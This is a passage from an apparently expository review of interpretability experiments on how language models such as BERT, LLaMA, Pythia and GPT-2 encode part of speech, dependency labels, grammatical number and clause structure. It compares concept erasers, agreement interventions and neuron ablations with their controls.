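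Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the amnesic probing experiments with both. The first figure in each cell of this table is word accuracy after erasure, and the second is accuracy after removing the same number of random directions. Before erasure, accuracy was 94.1 percent for visible words and 57.0 percent for hidden ones.

| Erased label | Eraser | Visible words | Hidden words |
|---|---|---|---|
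| Dependency label | INLP | 8.7 / 4.7 | 17.0 / 9.2 |
| Dependency label | Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 44.6 / 56.7 |
| Dependency label | LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 48.2 / 56.5 |
| Fine part of speech | INLP | 14.6 / 4.9 | 13.9 / 4.7 |
| Fine part of speech | Mean projection | 65.4 / 93.9 | 34.2 / 56.7 |
| Fine part of speech | LEACE | 71.0 / 94.0 | 37.6 / 56.6 |
| Coarse part of speech | INLP | 73.0 / 90.2 | 33.3 / 54.3 |
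| Coarse part of speech | Mean projection | 86.9 / 94.1 | 48.6 / 56.9 |
| Coarse part of speech | LEACE | 90.2 / 94.0 | 50.4 / 56.7 |

With INLP, erasing dependency labels or fine-grained part of speech now did less damage than random removal. With the milder erasers, random removal did almost no damage, so the losses are much easier to attribute to the labels. Restoring dependency labels for visible words brought accuracy to 96.8 percent after mean projection and 96.6 percent after LEACE, but only to 87.1 percent after INLP. Dependency labels seem to help BERT predict visible words, but they add about 7 to 15 percentage points of accuracy rather than 87.

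The random control is weaker than it looks, however, because it matches the number of directions and not the size of the change. For an orthogonal projection $P$, the cosine between a vector and its edited version is

$$\cos(x, Px) = \frac{\|Px\|}{\|x\|},$$

so its square is the share of the vector's squared length that survives. Removing 41 random directions from the visible-word vectors gave an average cosine of 0.97, which corresponds to a loss of about 6 percent. Mean projection for dependency labels gave 0.83, a loss of about 31 percent. A stricter control would remove directions that account for just as much of the vectors' length but do not predict the label.

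The re-run left out phrase boundaries because the data were not available. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues doubt that milder erasers would have revealed an effect where INLP showed none. They may be right about visible words, but INLP did show a small effect on hidden ones.

### Which words BERT gets wrong

Elazar and colleagues measured the accuracy lost for each class of hidden word when coarse part of speech was erased, and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did the same with their three erasers. The table gives the losses in percentage points, with gains shown as negative figures.

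| Class of word | INLP (Elazar and colleagues) | Random removal (Elazar and colleagues) | Mean projection (Dobrzeniecka and colleagues) | LEACE (Dobrzeniecka and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 65.7 | −1.2 | 67.7 | 67.7 |
| Conjunction | 73.7 | 5.1 | 80.0 | 60.0 |
| Pronoun | 37.1 | 8.4 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Particle | 77.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Preposition | 35.9 | 1.6 | 0.0 | −8.7 |
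| Punctuation | 33.7 | −0.3 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Adverb | 16.1 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 18.2 |
| Adjective | 11.9 | 3.8 | −4.2 | 0.0 |
| Verb | 11.7 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Noun | 8.7 | 4.0 | 5.1 | −0.9 |

The milder erasers mainly hurt the prediction of determiners, conjunctions and pronouns. The samples behind those two columns look tiny. The percentages could come from as few as 34 determiners, five conjunctions and two pronouns, so the pronoun figure means little by itself. But Elazar and colleagues also found large losses in all three classes, evidently with a much larger sample.

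To see why these words suffer most, split the surprisal of a word $w$ into the surprisal of its class $c$ and the surprisal of the word given its class:

$$-\log_2 p(w) = -\log_2 p(c) - \log_2 p(w \mid c).$$

Suppose BERT gives determiners a probability of 0.9 in some gap and "the" a probability of 0.8 among determiners. "The" then has a probability of 0.72 and is the top guess. If erasure lowers the class probability to 0.1 and changes nothing else, "the" drops to 0.08, and any word that suits the sentence's topic can become the top guess. Knowing that a missing word is a noun still leaves thousands of candidates, and BERT got 57 percent of nouns wrong even before the erasure.

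The errors fit this account. Elazar and colleagues looked at 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks. BERT predicted a noun or verb for 200 of them before the erasure and for 3,982 after it. The erased model often predicted the wrong kind of word for the gap, such as "rotate" in place of "and" in one sentence and "final" in place of "a" in another.

Erasing one distinction at a time gives similar results. When Elazar and colleagues erased only the difference between determiners and everything else, overall accuracy fell by 5.9 points. It fell by 1.4 points when they did the same for verbs, by 1.2 for nouns, and by up to 0.9 with random removal.

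Neither milder eraser lowered accuracy on verbs, the words that show agreement. A prediction counts as correct only if the verb has the right form, so the erasure apparently did not disrupt agreement in these sentences. But the verb figures are consistent with a sample of only 52 verbs, and few of those are likely to have followed an attractor.

### The choice of layer

All these results come from edits to the final layer. Elazar and colleagues also erased labels from earlier layers and then ran the remaining layers. Erasing coarse part of speech hurt prediction of masked words most around layer 3 and again at layer 12, and erasing phrase boundaries hurt it most in layers 5 to 7, although the losses were small.

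The layer where erasure does the most damage depends on the eraser. The *LEACE* paper repeats the part-of-speech experiment on visible words, layer by layer. INLP, which removed 360 dimensions, did the most damage at layer 6. LEACE removed only 17 dimensions, had little effect before layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11.

BERT can also rebuild what an edit removes. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the input words unmasked, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. A small loss in word prediction after an early edit may therefore mean only that the network recovered the information.

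### Erasing part of speech at every layer

The LEACE paper addresses this with concept scrubbing, which erases a property from the input to every layer. Because an edit to one layer changes the vectors in all later layers, the procedure works through the layers in order. It fits an eraser to the first layer's input, applies it, runs the edited vectors through that layer, and fits a new eraser to the result, repeating these steps up to the last layer. INLP is too destructive to use this way because the damage accumulates until the model produces gibberish.

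The experiment erased part-of-speech information from three sizes of Meta's original LLaMA model and four sizes of EleutherAI's Pythia. It used about four million tokens to fit the erasers and about four million more to measure the loss.

 The control removed a random subspace of the same size at every layer. The table gives the loss in bits per byte.

| Model | No edit | Random removal | LEACE | SAL | Unigram model |
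|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

SAL is an older eraser that resembles LEACE but does not adjust for correlations between features. The unigram model predicts each token from its overall frequency and ignores the context.

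For LLaMA 7B, the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. If the average token is four bytes long, perplexity rises from about 7 to about 120. Random removal leaves the loss unchanged to two decimal places. The LEACE paper takes this as strong evidence that these models rely heavily on part of speech.

Three of the four Pythia models end up worse than the unigram model. A model that lost every benefit of context and fell back on word frequencies would have a loss of 2.66 bits per byte. Any loss above that comes from misleading predictions, probably because the edits put later layers into states that never occurred in training. So although loss rises more in Pythia 6.9B than in Pythia 12B, this is not evidence that the smaller model relies more on part of speech. Minimal pairs would not be very informative for these models either, because models this badly damaged would probably fail almost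 any test of grammar.

The LLaMA results are easier to interpret. The unedited 7B model is 2.21 bits per byte better than the unigram model. After scrubbing, it is still 1.17 better, so it keeps about half the benefit of context. The 30B model keeps about 41 percent. This might mean larger models depend more on part of speech, but they also have more layers, so the procedure edits them more times.

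After SAL, every model predicts words worse than the unigram model does, and the LEACE paper notes that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated the effect of part of speech. LEACE could also overestimate it, since even a minimal edit can damage other information the model uses.

### Narrower concepts and a different readout

The LEACE paper calls for experiments on "concepts much narrower than part-of-speech", with behavioral measures to check whether scrubbing changes a model as expected. Kumon and Yanaka (2025) did something close to this in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, using small models they trained from scratch to translate artificial English sentences into Japanese or logical formulas.

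In the training sentences, prepositional phrases modified only direct objects, as in "The child broke a cup on the table". In the test sentences, they modified indirect objects, as in "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat". The translation model got 47 percent of the test sentences exactly right. Kumon and Yanaka then searched for a subset of its weights that did better on the test sentences and found one that scored 91 percent.

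Scrubbing all phrase boundaries from this subset reduced its accuracy almost to zero, but scrubbing only the boundaries around modified indirect objects reduced it much less. Kumon and Yanaka reason that a model that built its translation from the structure of the sentence would have failed in both cases, so the subset must also have had another way of handling these sentences. Scrubbing all phrase boundaries would not have revealed this on its own.

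They also checked for general damage by training a linear probe to translate individual content words, a task that requires no syntax. The probe got every content word right in 88 percent of sentences before phrase boundaries were erased and 84 percent afterward, so lost vocabulary is unlikely to explain the near-total failure at translating sentences.

Elazar and colleagues erased similar phrase start and end labels from BERT, with hardly any effect on word prediction. The two experiments also differ in model, eraser and number of layers, so the choice of measure may not fully explain the different results. But it could explain much of the difference, because attaching a phrase to the wrong noun ruins a translation, whereas most words in ordinary text can be predicted without knowing where phrases start and end.

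### Removing attention heads and syntactic averages

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, removed attention heads from GPT-2 instead of directions from its vectors. They trained prompts that made GPT-2 name the part of speech of a word, the type of a phrase and three other properties. For each property, they found the 96 of GPT-2's 144 heads most useful for the task, removed them and measured the model's loss on Wikipedia text.

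The loss rose from 3.42 to 7.21 without the part-of-speech heads, to 7.17 without the phrase-type heads, and to 6.94 without 96 random heads. Assuming natural logarithms, perplexity rose from about 31 to 1,350, 1,300 and 1,030 respectively. Removing random heads therefore raised the loss by 94 percent as much as removing the phrase-type heads. Li and colleagues warn that the remaining difference may not be due to the property alone, since the heads could also have had other functions.

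The phrase task also tests less structure than its name implies, because the prompt supplies the phrase. Given "is a global brand", for example, GPT-2 only has to label it a verb phrase. It doesn't have to identify where the phrase begins or ends, or which larger phrase contains it.

*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, first released in January 2026, applies erasure to DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model. For each sentence, the experiment averages the vectors of other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech, then removes the direction of that average from the sentence's vector. This lowered a linear probe's accuracy at identifying the sequence from 85 percent to 10 percent. Removing the average for a different sequence lowered it only to 81 percent. Accuracy at matching sentences to their paraphrases, a test of meaning, rose slightly from 85 percent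 to 90 percent.

This is a cleaner separation of syntax from meaning than INLP achieved in BERT, but both readouts are computed from the vectors. The study did not test the model's word predictions after the edit, so it shows that the information is linearly accessible, not that DeepSeek-V3 uses it. Two sentences can also have the same sequence of parts of speech but different structures. For example, "with a knife" modifies the verb in "She cut the bread with a knife", while "about the war" modifies the noun "book" in "She read the book about the war".

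### Why these losses are not evidence of nested structure

The results with milder erasers are good evidence that part of speech and dependency labels help BERT to predict words, and the LLaMA results support the same conclusion about part of speech in GPT-style models. Dependency labels come from a syntax tree, but they overlap heavily with part of speech. Nearly every determiner has the dependency label "determiner", for example, so erasing the dependency labels also erases which words are determiners. Some of the drop in prediction performance must therefore come from losing part of speech rather than information about the tree.

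Even the labels "subject" and "object" are partly predictable from the words themselves. In *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) trained probes to tell subjects from objects. For most nouns, a probe succeeded even on the vectors that enter BERT's first layer, which context has not yet affected. In a sentence about chopping, for example, "chef" is usually the subject and "onion" the object, so a probe can often label them correctly from the words alone.

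In sentences like "The onion chopped the chef", the probes succeeded only in later layers. When Papadimitriou and colleagues scrambled the words locally, moving none by more than two places, accuracy on nouns in such unusual roles fell almost to chance. The labels in BERT's later layers therefore reflect word order as well as vocabulary. An eraser removes both kinds of information at once, and average word accuracy cannot separate their effects. These experiments could have separated them by erasing part of speech first and then measuring how much more damage erasing dependency labels did, or by scoring the erasure only on sentences with unusual subjects and objects, but none did either.

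Finally, suppose a model has no nested structure. It predicts the class of the next word from the class of the previous word, then picks a word from that class according to frequency. After a determiner, it gives nouns a probability of 0.7. If erasure hides the class of the previous word, the model uses the overall share of nouns instead, say 0.2, and the surprisal of every noun after a determiner rises by 1.8 bits. Similar losses at other positions would raise perplexity steeply, and the model would indeed have been relying on part of speech.

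After "The keys to the cabinet", this model assigns a higher probability to whichever of "is" and "are" is more common, both before and after the erasure. The margin between the two verbs does not change because the model never tracked the subject. A model that builds full syntax trees could show the same rise in perplexity, so we can't use the rise to tell which kind of model BERT or LLaMA is.

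## Interventions scored by subject-verb agreement

A model can predict most words in ordinary text without tracking which noun is the subject of which verb. Lasri and colleagues therefore argue that an erasure experiment should start from a task that a model can't do without the erased property. For grammatical number, that task is subject-verb agreement. Given "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies", the model has to assign a higher probability to "goes" than to "go", which it can't do reliably without encoding that "boy" is singular. The model must also do well on the task before the erasure, since otherwise there is no reason to think it uses the property.

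BERT meets this condition, which makes a null result easier to interpret. If linear probes can no longer detect number after erasure but BERT still gets agreement right, the eraser must have missed the encoding BERT uses. With masked-word accuracy, a null result could also mean that few of the masked words depended on number.

### Erasing number from BERT

Lasri and colleagues used sentences from Linzen and colleagues' Wikipedia collection. They applied INLP one layer at a time to either the subject noun or the masked verb, with a separate eraser for each. The table gives the loss in agreement accuracy in percentage points. Layer 0 is the input to BERT's first layer.

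| Layer | Number erased from the subject | Number erased from the masked verb |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 4 |
| 1 | 32 | 1 |
| 2 | 27 | 1 |
| 3 | 29 | 1 |
| 4 | 28 | 1 |
| 5 | 29 | 0 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

The erasers removed between 1 and 70 directions. Removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy by 6 points for the subject and 3 for the masked verb at layer 0, and by at most 1 point anywhere else. A total loss of number would reduce accuracy to that of always guessing the more common verb form, which is above 50 percent because singular and plural verbs are not equally common in this collection.

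Lasri and colleagues place the transfer of the subject's number to the verb's position between layers 3 and 8. Erasing number at the subject lowers agreement scores only until this transfer is complete, while erasing it at the verb lowers them only afterward, because before then later layers can supply it again. Lasri and colleagues also found that preventing the verb's position from attending to the subject over a range of layers lowered scores by only about 10 points, while preventing every token from attending to the subject lowered them by up to 40, so most of the information reaches the verb through other words.

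BERT also encodes number differently in nouns and verbs. Lasri and colleagues found no harm from applying a verb-fitted eraser to the subject or a noun-fitted eraser to the masked verb. This control shows that removing directions found by an INLP classifier is not harmful in itself.

A single probe trained on nouns and verbs together could predict number from both almost perfectly. The matching eraser affected agreement when applied at the subject but had little effect at the masked verb. A researcher who applied only this eraser, and only at the verb, might have wrongly concluded that BERT doesn't use number there.

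### Reversing number

A further test is to give the model the wrong number. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, ran INLP for up to eight rounds to find directions $b_1, \dots, b_k$ that encode the subject's number in BERT, and changed each hidden vector $h$ to

$$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{k} (h \cdot b_j)\, b_j.$$

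Setting $\alpha$ to 1 erases grammatical number, and setting it to 2 replaces it with the opposite number at the same strength. The main results use eight directions and $\alpha = 5$, which reverses each coordinate and makes it four times as large. Accuracy should fall to about 50 percent if the edit only destroys information, and toward zero if it makes BERT treat singular subjects as plural and plural subjects as singular.

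The test sentences had a relative clause between the subject and the verb, as in "The author that the teachers admire is happy." BERT originally chose the correct verb in 91.7 percent of cases. After Hao and Linzen reversed grammatical number at every position in layer 8, it chose the wrong verb in 84.6 percent. They got similar results with 25 other BERT models trained from different random starting points.

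Reversing only the subject's vector in layer 8 had a much weaker effect, leaving accuracy at 57.5 percent, because some sentences show the subject's number more than once. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" also shows that the author is singular. Reversing the subject alone in any layer up to the sixth brought accuracy close to zero in sentences without such a cue, but had no effect in sentences with one. Reversing the embedded verb as well still had no effect in those sentences. An edit to one word can therefore fail because the model has copies of the information elsewhere.

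Directions fitted to subject nouns stopped working in layers 10 to 12. When Hao and Linzen fitted them to the main verb's position instead, reversing them at layer 12 lowered accuracy to 7.6 percent. This is consistent with Lasri and colleagues' finding that nouns and verbs have separate encodings.

Hao and Linzen also measured perplexity on words other than nouns and verbs. Editing these words along the number directions did not change perplexity, while the same operation on eight random directions multiplied it by 52.8. This contrast may partly reflect the size of the edits. Eight random directions out of 768 hold on average about 1 percent of a vector's squared length, or about 10 percent of its length, so subtracting that part five times moves the vector by about half its length. A preposition has no number, so its vector may have hardly any length along the number directions, in which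 case the targeted edit barely moved it. The result still suggests that the number directions carry little else that matters for predicting such words. It does not show whether reversing the number of the nouns themselves disturbs the prediction of other words.

Other models also encode grammatical number simply. *LEACE* gives a one-dimensional subspace for English verb number, and according to *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023), moving a model's representation along it controls whether the model generates singular or plural verbs. This intervention worked for verb number in two language models but failed for grammatical gender in French.

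Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, reports a single direction for grammatical number in each of six models, from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to Qwen2.5 (the 32-billion-parameter version). The method looks for directions along which the hidden vectors vary a lot and to which the model's preference for "are" and "were" over "is" and "was" is sensitive. Removing the direction made the models worse at matching verbs to subjects. Reversing it inverted their preference and, when they generated text freely, swapped singular and plural throughout.

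A third kind of edit swaps number between two real sentences. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, pair sentences such as "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are". They train a single direction $a$ so that replacing one sentence's coordinate along it with the other's,

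$$\tilde{h} = h + \big((h' - h) \cdot a\big)\, a,$$

makes the model prefer the other sentence's verb. They did this for every layer and every position in the template. In early layers, the swap worked at the subject, in middle layers at "near", and in late layers at "cabinet", the last word before the verb.

A direction trained in one language also worked in others, and it worked better when the two languages had more similar syntax. As a control, Boguraev and colleagues kept the same contexts but scored arbitrary continuations such as "dog" and "run". The swaps had consistently less effect on these, so they were not just making one arbitrary word more likely than another.

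In reliability tests by Canby and colleagues, edits that substitute another value did better than erasers. The most reliable edits also had the most consistent effects on the model's behavior.

### The number and the noun it comes from

To choose a verb, a model has to find the subject and then copy its number. The experiments on number alter what the model copies, so they would have much the same result whether the model found the subject through phrase structure or by taking the first noun in the sentence. This table shows what would happen to the verb in "The skater the officers love is happy" under each method.

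| Intervention | Model that uses clause structure | Model that uses the first noun |
|---|---|---|
| None | right | right |
| Erase the number of both nouns | chance | chance |
| Reverse the number of both nouns | wrong | wrong |
| Mark the verb as inside the relative clause | wrong | right |

An experiment that erases or reverses number can be excellent without helping to show whether a model uses hierarchical structure. Lasri and colleagues say explicitly that they use agreement to study how BERT encodes number and make no claim about its syntactic abilities. The swaps by Boguraev and colleagues have the same limit, and the subject in their agreement sentences is also the first noun.

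In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) looked for the neurons in GPT-2 that compute grammatical number. Their method learns which neurons to keep within one block of the network so that the block's outputs fall into two clusters, one for singular and one for plural. They then removed these neurons, which they call a circuit, from the full model and compared its predictions for "is" and "are".

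A circuit in the first layer of GPT-2 small extracts a noun's number from the word itself. Lepori and colleagues located it using nouns that were not subjects, such as "parents" in "the farmer near the parents", but removing it still lowered agreement accuracy nearly to chance, presumably because the model could no longer extract the number of any noun and so had none to copy.

Another circuit, in the attention block of layer 6, computes the subject's grammatical number at the last word before the verb, even when another noun comes in between. Removing it lowered accuracy substantially, including on sentences with two intervening nouns, which the search had not used. For both circuits, removing the same number of random neurons made little or no difference.

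The layer-6 circuit might select the subject, or it might only carry the grammatical number of a noun that the model has already selected. If it selects the subject, removing it might make the verb agree with the nearest noun.

Lepori and colleagues list the fifteen most probable next tokens for two prompts. For "The surgeons behind the dancer", removing the circuit moved "was" and "is" ahead of "were", and "are" dropped off the list. For "The book from the executives", "were" and "are" replaced "was" and "is". Both changes favor the nearer noun, which suggests a loss of selection. Two prompts are far too few to confirm this.

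The same search found no comparable agreement circuit in GPT-2 Medium. Lepori and colleagues suggest that the model may have several circuits that do the same job, so that removing any one of them has little effect.

### How number travels in Pythia

In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) give the most detailed account of the copying step, using Pythia-70m, a very small model with 70 million parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden vector as a short list of features from a large learned dictionary. For pairs such as "The dog in the park" and "The dogs in the park", they swapped one feature's value between the two and measured how the model's preference for singular verbs changed, using 367 verb pairs instead of only "is" and "are".

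Nearly all the noun features that mattered marked plurals, and Pythia seems to treat the singular as the default. In sentences with a relative clause, giving a plural subject the singular value of the strongest input feature reproduced 64 percent of the difference in verb preference between the singular and plural sentences. The opposite swap reproduced only 21 percent. Most such features also marked plurals in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, although in Llama adding the plural feature generally had at least as large an effect as removing it.

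Erasing grammatical number from a model like this should lead to singular verbs everywhere instead of random guesses, so an experiment with only singular subjects would show no loss of accuracy.

Solinsky and Pakhomov found two routes from subject to verb. One goes directly from the subject to the last word before the verb, and the other passes through the word just after the subject, such as "that". When the main subject is plural, a plural feature from the second route appears throughout the relative clause, including on words unrelated to the main verb.

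After "The boys that the mother", the next verb should agree with "mother", but the plural feature from "boys" is also present at the last word and causes errors inside the clause. Removing the feature there increased the model's preference for singular verbs and undid much of the distracting effect of "boys". So in this small model, number information crosses a clause boundary that it would not cross in a strictly hierarchical procedure.

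How Pythia selects the subject remains unclear. An attention head selects which earlier word to draw on by comparing a query vector from the current word with a key vector from each candidate, so the selection should be visible in those vectors. Solinsky and Pakhomov took one head that carries number from subject to verb and removed features from its query vector one at a time. Removing about 11.0 percent of the features weakened the connection between a plural-noun feature and a plural-verb feature by more than half in each case, compared with 11.6 percent of random directions. They concluded that the feature dictionary was of no use for this purpose and ended the analysis.

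They also found a feature that strongly promoted plural verbs when they set it artificially at the end of a prompt. In normal operation, its value at that position depended on the noun inside the relative clause and not on the main subject, so Pythia was not using it for main-subject agreement. Steering a model with a direction is therefore not enough to show that the model normally uses that direction for the task. It helps to check that the direction takes clearly different values in ordinary sentences with singular and plural main subjects.

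### Flipping clause membership

In the relative-clause study introduced in the opening section, Ravfogel and colleagues altered the structural part directly. Their method, AlterRep, changes whether the masked verb's vector marks the verb as inside or outside a relative clause, without changing the nouns' number.

They first ran eight rounds of INLP on generated sentences to learn directions that separate words inside a relative clause from words outside one. All the verbs were in the past tense so that the classifiers could not use number agreement. The same words appeared both inside and outside relative clauses. For example, "book" is inside one in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" but not in "My cousin liked the book and hated movies".

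The eight directions $w_1, \dots, w_8$, scaled to length one, span an eight-dimensional subspace of BERT's 768 dimensions. Let $h^N$ be the part of the vector that lies outside this subspace. The two edited versions are

$$h^{+} = h^N + \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{8} |w_j \cdot h|\, w_j, \qquad h^{-} = h^N - \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{8} |w_j \cdot h|\, w_j.$$

All eight classifiers classify the word as inside a relative clause in $h^{+}$ and outside one in $h^{-}$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ reflects any coordinate on the wrong side of its boundary across that boundary and leaves the others unchanged. Ravfogel and colleagues used $\alpha = 4$, so a coordinate of −0.5, which means "outside", becomes 2 in $h^{+}$ and −2 in $h^{-}$. $h^N$ does not change.

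They tested 1,750 sentences per construction, all with "is" or "are" as the main verb. They edited the masked verb's vector at one layer, ran the remaining layers and recorded the error probability. This is the probability of the wrong verb divided by the total probability of "is" and "are".

In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the correct verb is "is". If BERT uses clause membership to find the subject, marking the gap as inside the relative clause should make "are" more likely, to agree with "officers". Marking it more firmly as outside should make "is" more likely. If both nouns are singular, or if there is no relative clause, neither edit should have an effect. If BERT has a general representation of relative clauses, directions learned from one type of clause should also work on others. The table gives the largest average changes, in percentage points.

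| Sentences | Edit | Predicted error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative clause with attractor | Inside | Higher | Up 14 at layer 7 |
| Relative clause with attractor | Outside | Lower | Down 2 at layer 6, within the error bars |
| The same, where BERT was wrong at first | Outside | Lower | Down 16 at layer 6 |
| Relative clause without attractor | Either | No change | No significant change |
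| No relative clause | Either | No change | No significant change |
| Different type of relative clause, with attractor | Inside | Higher | Same pattern, but smaller |

The "outside" edit had little room to help, since BERT was already right 95 percent of the time and its average error probability was 8 percent. Among the sentences BERT had got wrong, the edit switched its preference to the correct verb in up to 30 percent of cases. Edits along ten sets of random directions caused very small changes at most, and these did not follow the predicted pattern.

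The predicted effects appeared only in the middle layers, about layers 5 to 8, although a probe could detect clause membership with over 90 percent accuracy in every layer after the input. In BERT-large, the effects appeared in layers 12 to 17 of 24. In most of the smaller versions, the "inside" edit raised errors more than random edits did in at least one layer, but the "outside" edit did not lower them. The smallest version, with two layers, showed none of the predicted effects.

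### Why the direction of the change matters

Almost any damage to a model can lower its accuracy, so a drop has many possible explanations. The clause experiment tested predictions about where errors would rise, where they would fall and where they would stay the same. General damage could produce the rise, but it would be unlikely to produce all three results.

If the "inside" edit had only weakened BERT's preferences, halving the log-odds between the two verbs, an error probability of 8 percent would have risen to 23 percent. That 15-point increase is close to the 14 points that Ravfogel and colleagues observed. But in a sentence without an attractor, an error probability of 1 percent would also have risen, to 9 percent, and they found no significant change in such sentences. When they doubled $\alpha$ to 8, errors began to rise in these control sentences too, though much less than in those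 with attractors, so the controls could reveal general damage.

The improvement on sentences that BERT had got wrong is weaker evidence on its own. BERT gives the wrong verb a higher probability in those sentences, so an edit that only evened out the probabilities would also lower the error. But such an edit would not make the correct verb more probable than the wrong one, which the actual edit did in some of these sentences.

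The "inside" and "outside" edits can also change a vector by different amounts. A coordinate of −0.5 moves by 2.5 to reach 2 but by 1.5 to reach −2. This could explain part of the difference between their effects. Moving each vector equally far in both directions would make the comparison fairer.

Hao and Linzen contrast their near-total reversal with the much smaller effects in earlier work, including this study. They put the largest of those earlier effects at no more than 35 points, and take the small effects as a sign that those models relied only in small part on linear encodings. The effect for clause membership could also be small because the rest of the sentence still shows where the clause ends after the edit. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the clause already has a verb, "love", so later layers can work out that the gap is outside it. Reversing number at every position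 leaves far less evidence of the original number. A 14-point effect on a structural property can therefore be more informative about hierarchy than a 76-point effect on number.

The conclusions that the clause experiment supports also depend on the type of relative clause. In "The skater the officers love", a verb inside the clause would agree with "officers". In "The officers that love the skater", it would agree with the head noun, just as the main verb does ("the officers that love the skater and are nice"), so marking the gap as inside that clause should make no difference to a model that follows English grammar. Yet Ravfogel and colleagues predict more errors for this type too, and their main figures average over five types of clause, three of which are like this one.

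In both examples, the noun inside the clause is also the noun nearest the gap. If errors rose only for clauses like "the officers love", BERT would be making the verb agree with the subject of the clause in which the edit had placed it. If errors rose equally for all five types, the edit may just have weakened BERT's link to the main subject, so that the verb agreed with the nearest noun instead. Reporting the five types separately would distinguish these explanations.

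## Damage to model components scored on several measures

Erasure starts from a labeled property, such as grammatical number, and removes the directions that encode it. Researchers can also ablate, or disable, parts of the model itself: neurons, attention heads, or the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in the hidden vectors. Ablating a component removes everything it does, so the label "agreement neuron" is only a guess about a neuron's function. A drop in agreement accuracy doesn't confirm the guess, because the neuron may matter just as much for facts or word frequencies. Several recent experiments therefore score the same damaged model on more than one measure.

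### Clamping 1 percent of the neurons

Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, made the most informative comparison of this kind. Every layer of a transformer contains a block of neurons that processes each token's vector separately. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries and passes it through an activation function. In many older networks, this function replaced every negative sum with zero. Llama, Mistral and Qwen use a smoother one,

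$$\mathrm{SiLU}(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-x}},$$

which turns a sum of −1 into −0.27 and a sum of −4 into −0.07. Two tokens can therefore get different outputs from a neuron even if both sums are negative.

A small share of neurons have sums that are far from a bell curve, often with separate clusters of negative values. Kong and colleagues measure this with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the standardized values would have to move to form a bell curve. They took the 1 percent of neurons in each layer with the largest distance and replaced only their negative sums with zero. In the example above, both tokens would get an output of zero. This selection uses no ungrammatical sentences, so it can't favor neurons that happen to respond to the errors in a particular grammar test.

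They compared this with two controls. One clamps a random 1 percent of neurons in the same way. The other, a perplexity-matched control, clamps the neurons whose sums are closest to a bell curve, adding more until perplexity on Wikipedia text rises as much as it did with the selected 1 percent. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column averages eight multiple-choice benchmarks covering science, common sense, reading and truthfulness.

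| Model | Neurons clamped | BLiMP | Marvin and Linzen's pairs | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 81.2 | 84.4 | 73.8 |
| | Selected 1% | 77.5 | 55.2 | 69.9 |
| | Matched control, 40% | 81.5 | 85.9 | 63.3 |
| | Random 1% | 81.1 | 84.1 | 73.9 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 83.3 | 84.6 | 73.2 |
| | Selected 1% | 77.9 | 54.6 | 72.3 |
| | Matched control, 50% | 82.8 | 87.2 | 65.1 |
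| | Random 1% | 83.2 | 84.5 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 82.5 | 84.8 | 74.9 |
| | Selected 1% | 80.6 | 78.6 | 72.9 |
| | Matched control, 20% | 81.3 | 82.4 | 73.2 |
| | Random 1% | 82.4 | 84.7 | 74.8 |

In Llama and Mistral, clamping the selected neurons lowered accuracy on Marvin and Linzen's pairs to about 55 percent, close to chance, while the matched control raised it slightly. On the general benchmarks, the control did more damage. It raised Llama's average error by about 11 points, compared with about 4 for the selected neurons, and Mistral's by about 8, compared with about 1. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, was an exception in both models.

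Neuropsychologists call this crossed pattern a double dissociation. If one patient loses speech but keeps face recognition, speech may just be the more fragile ability. A second patient with the opposite loss rules that out. Similarly, if grammar tests were just more sensitive to damage than general benchmarks, the matched control would have lowered grammar scores too.

Qwen doesn't show the crossed pattern. Clamping its selected neurons did more harm than the control on both grammar tests, but also slightly more on the general benchmarks, where the average loss was 2.0 points against 1.7 for the control. This may be partly because clamping 1 percent of neurons is a milder intervention in Qwen than in Llama and Mistral. Clamping the top 2 percent doubled perplexity in those two models, but in Qwen it took 5 percent. A comparison at 5 percent would show whether Qwen's grammar depends less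 on these neurons.

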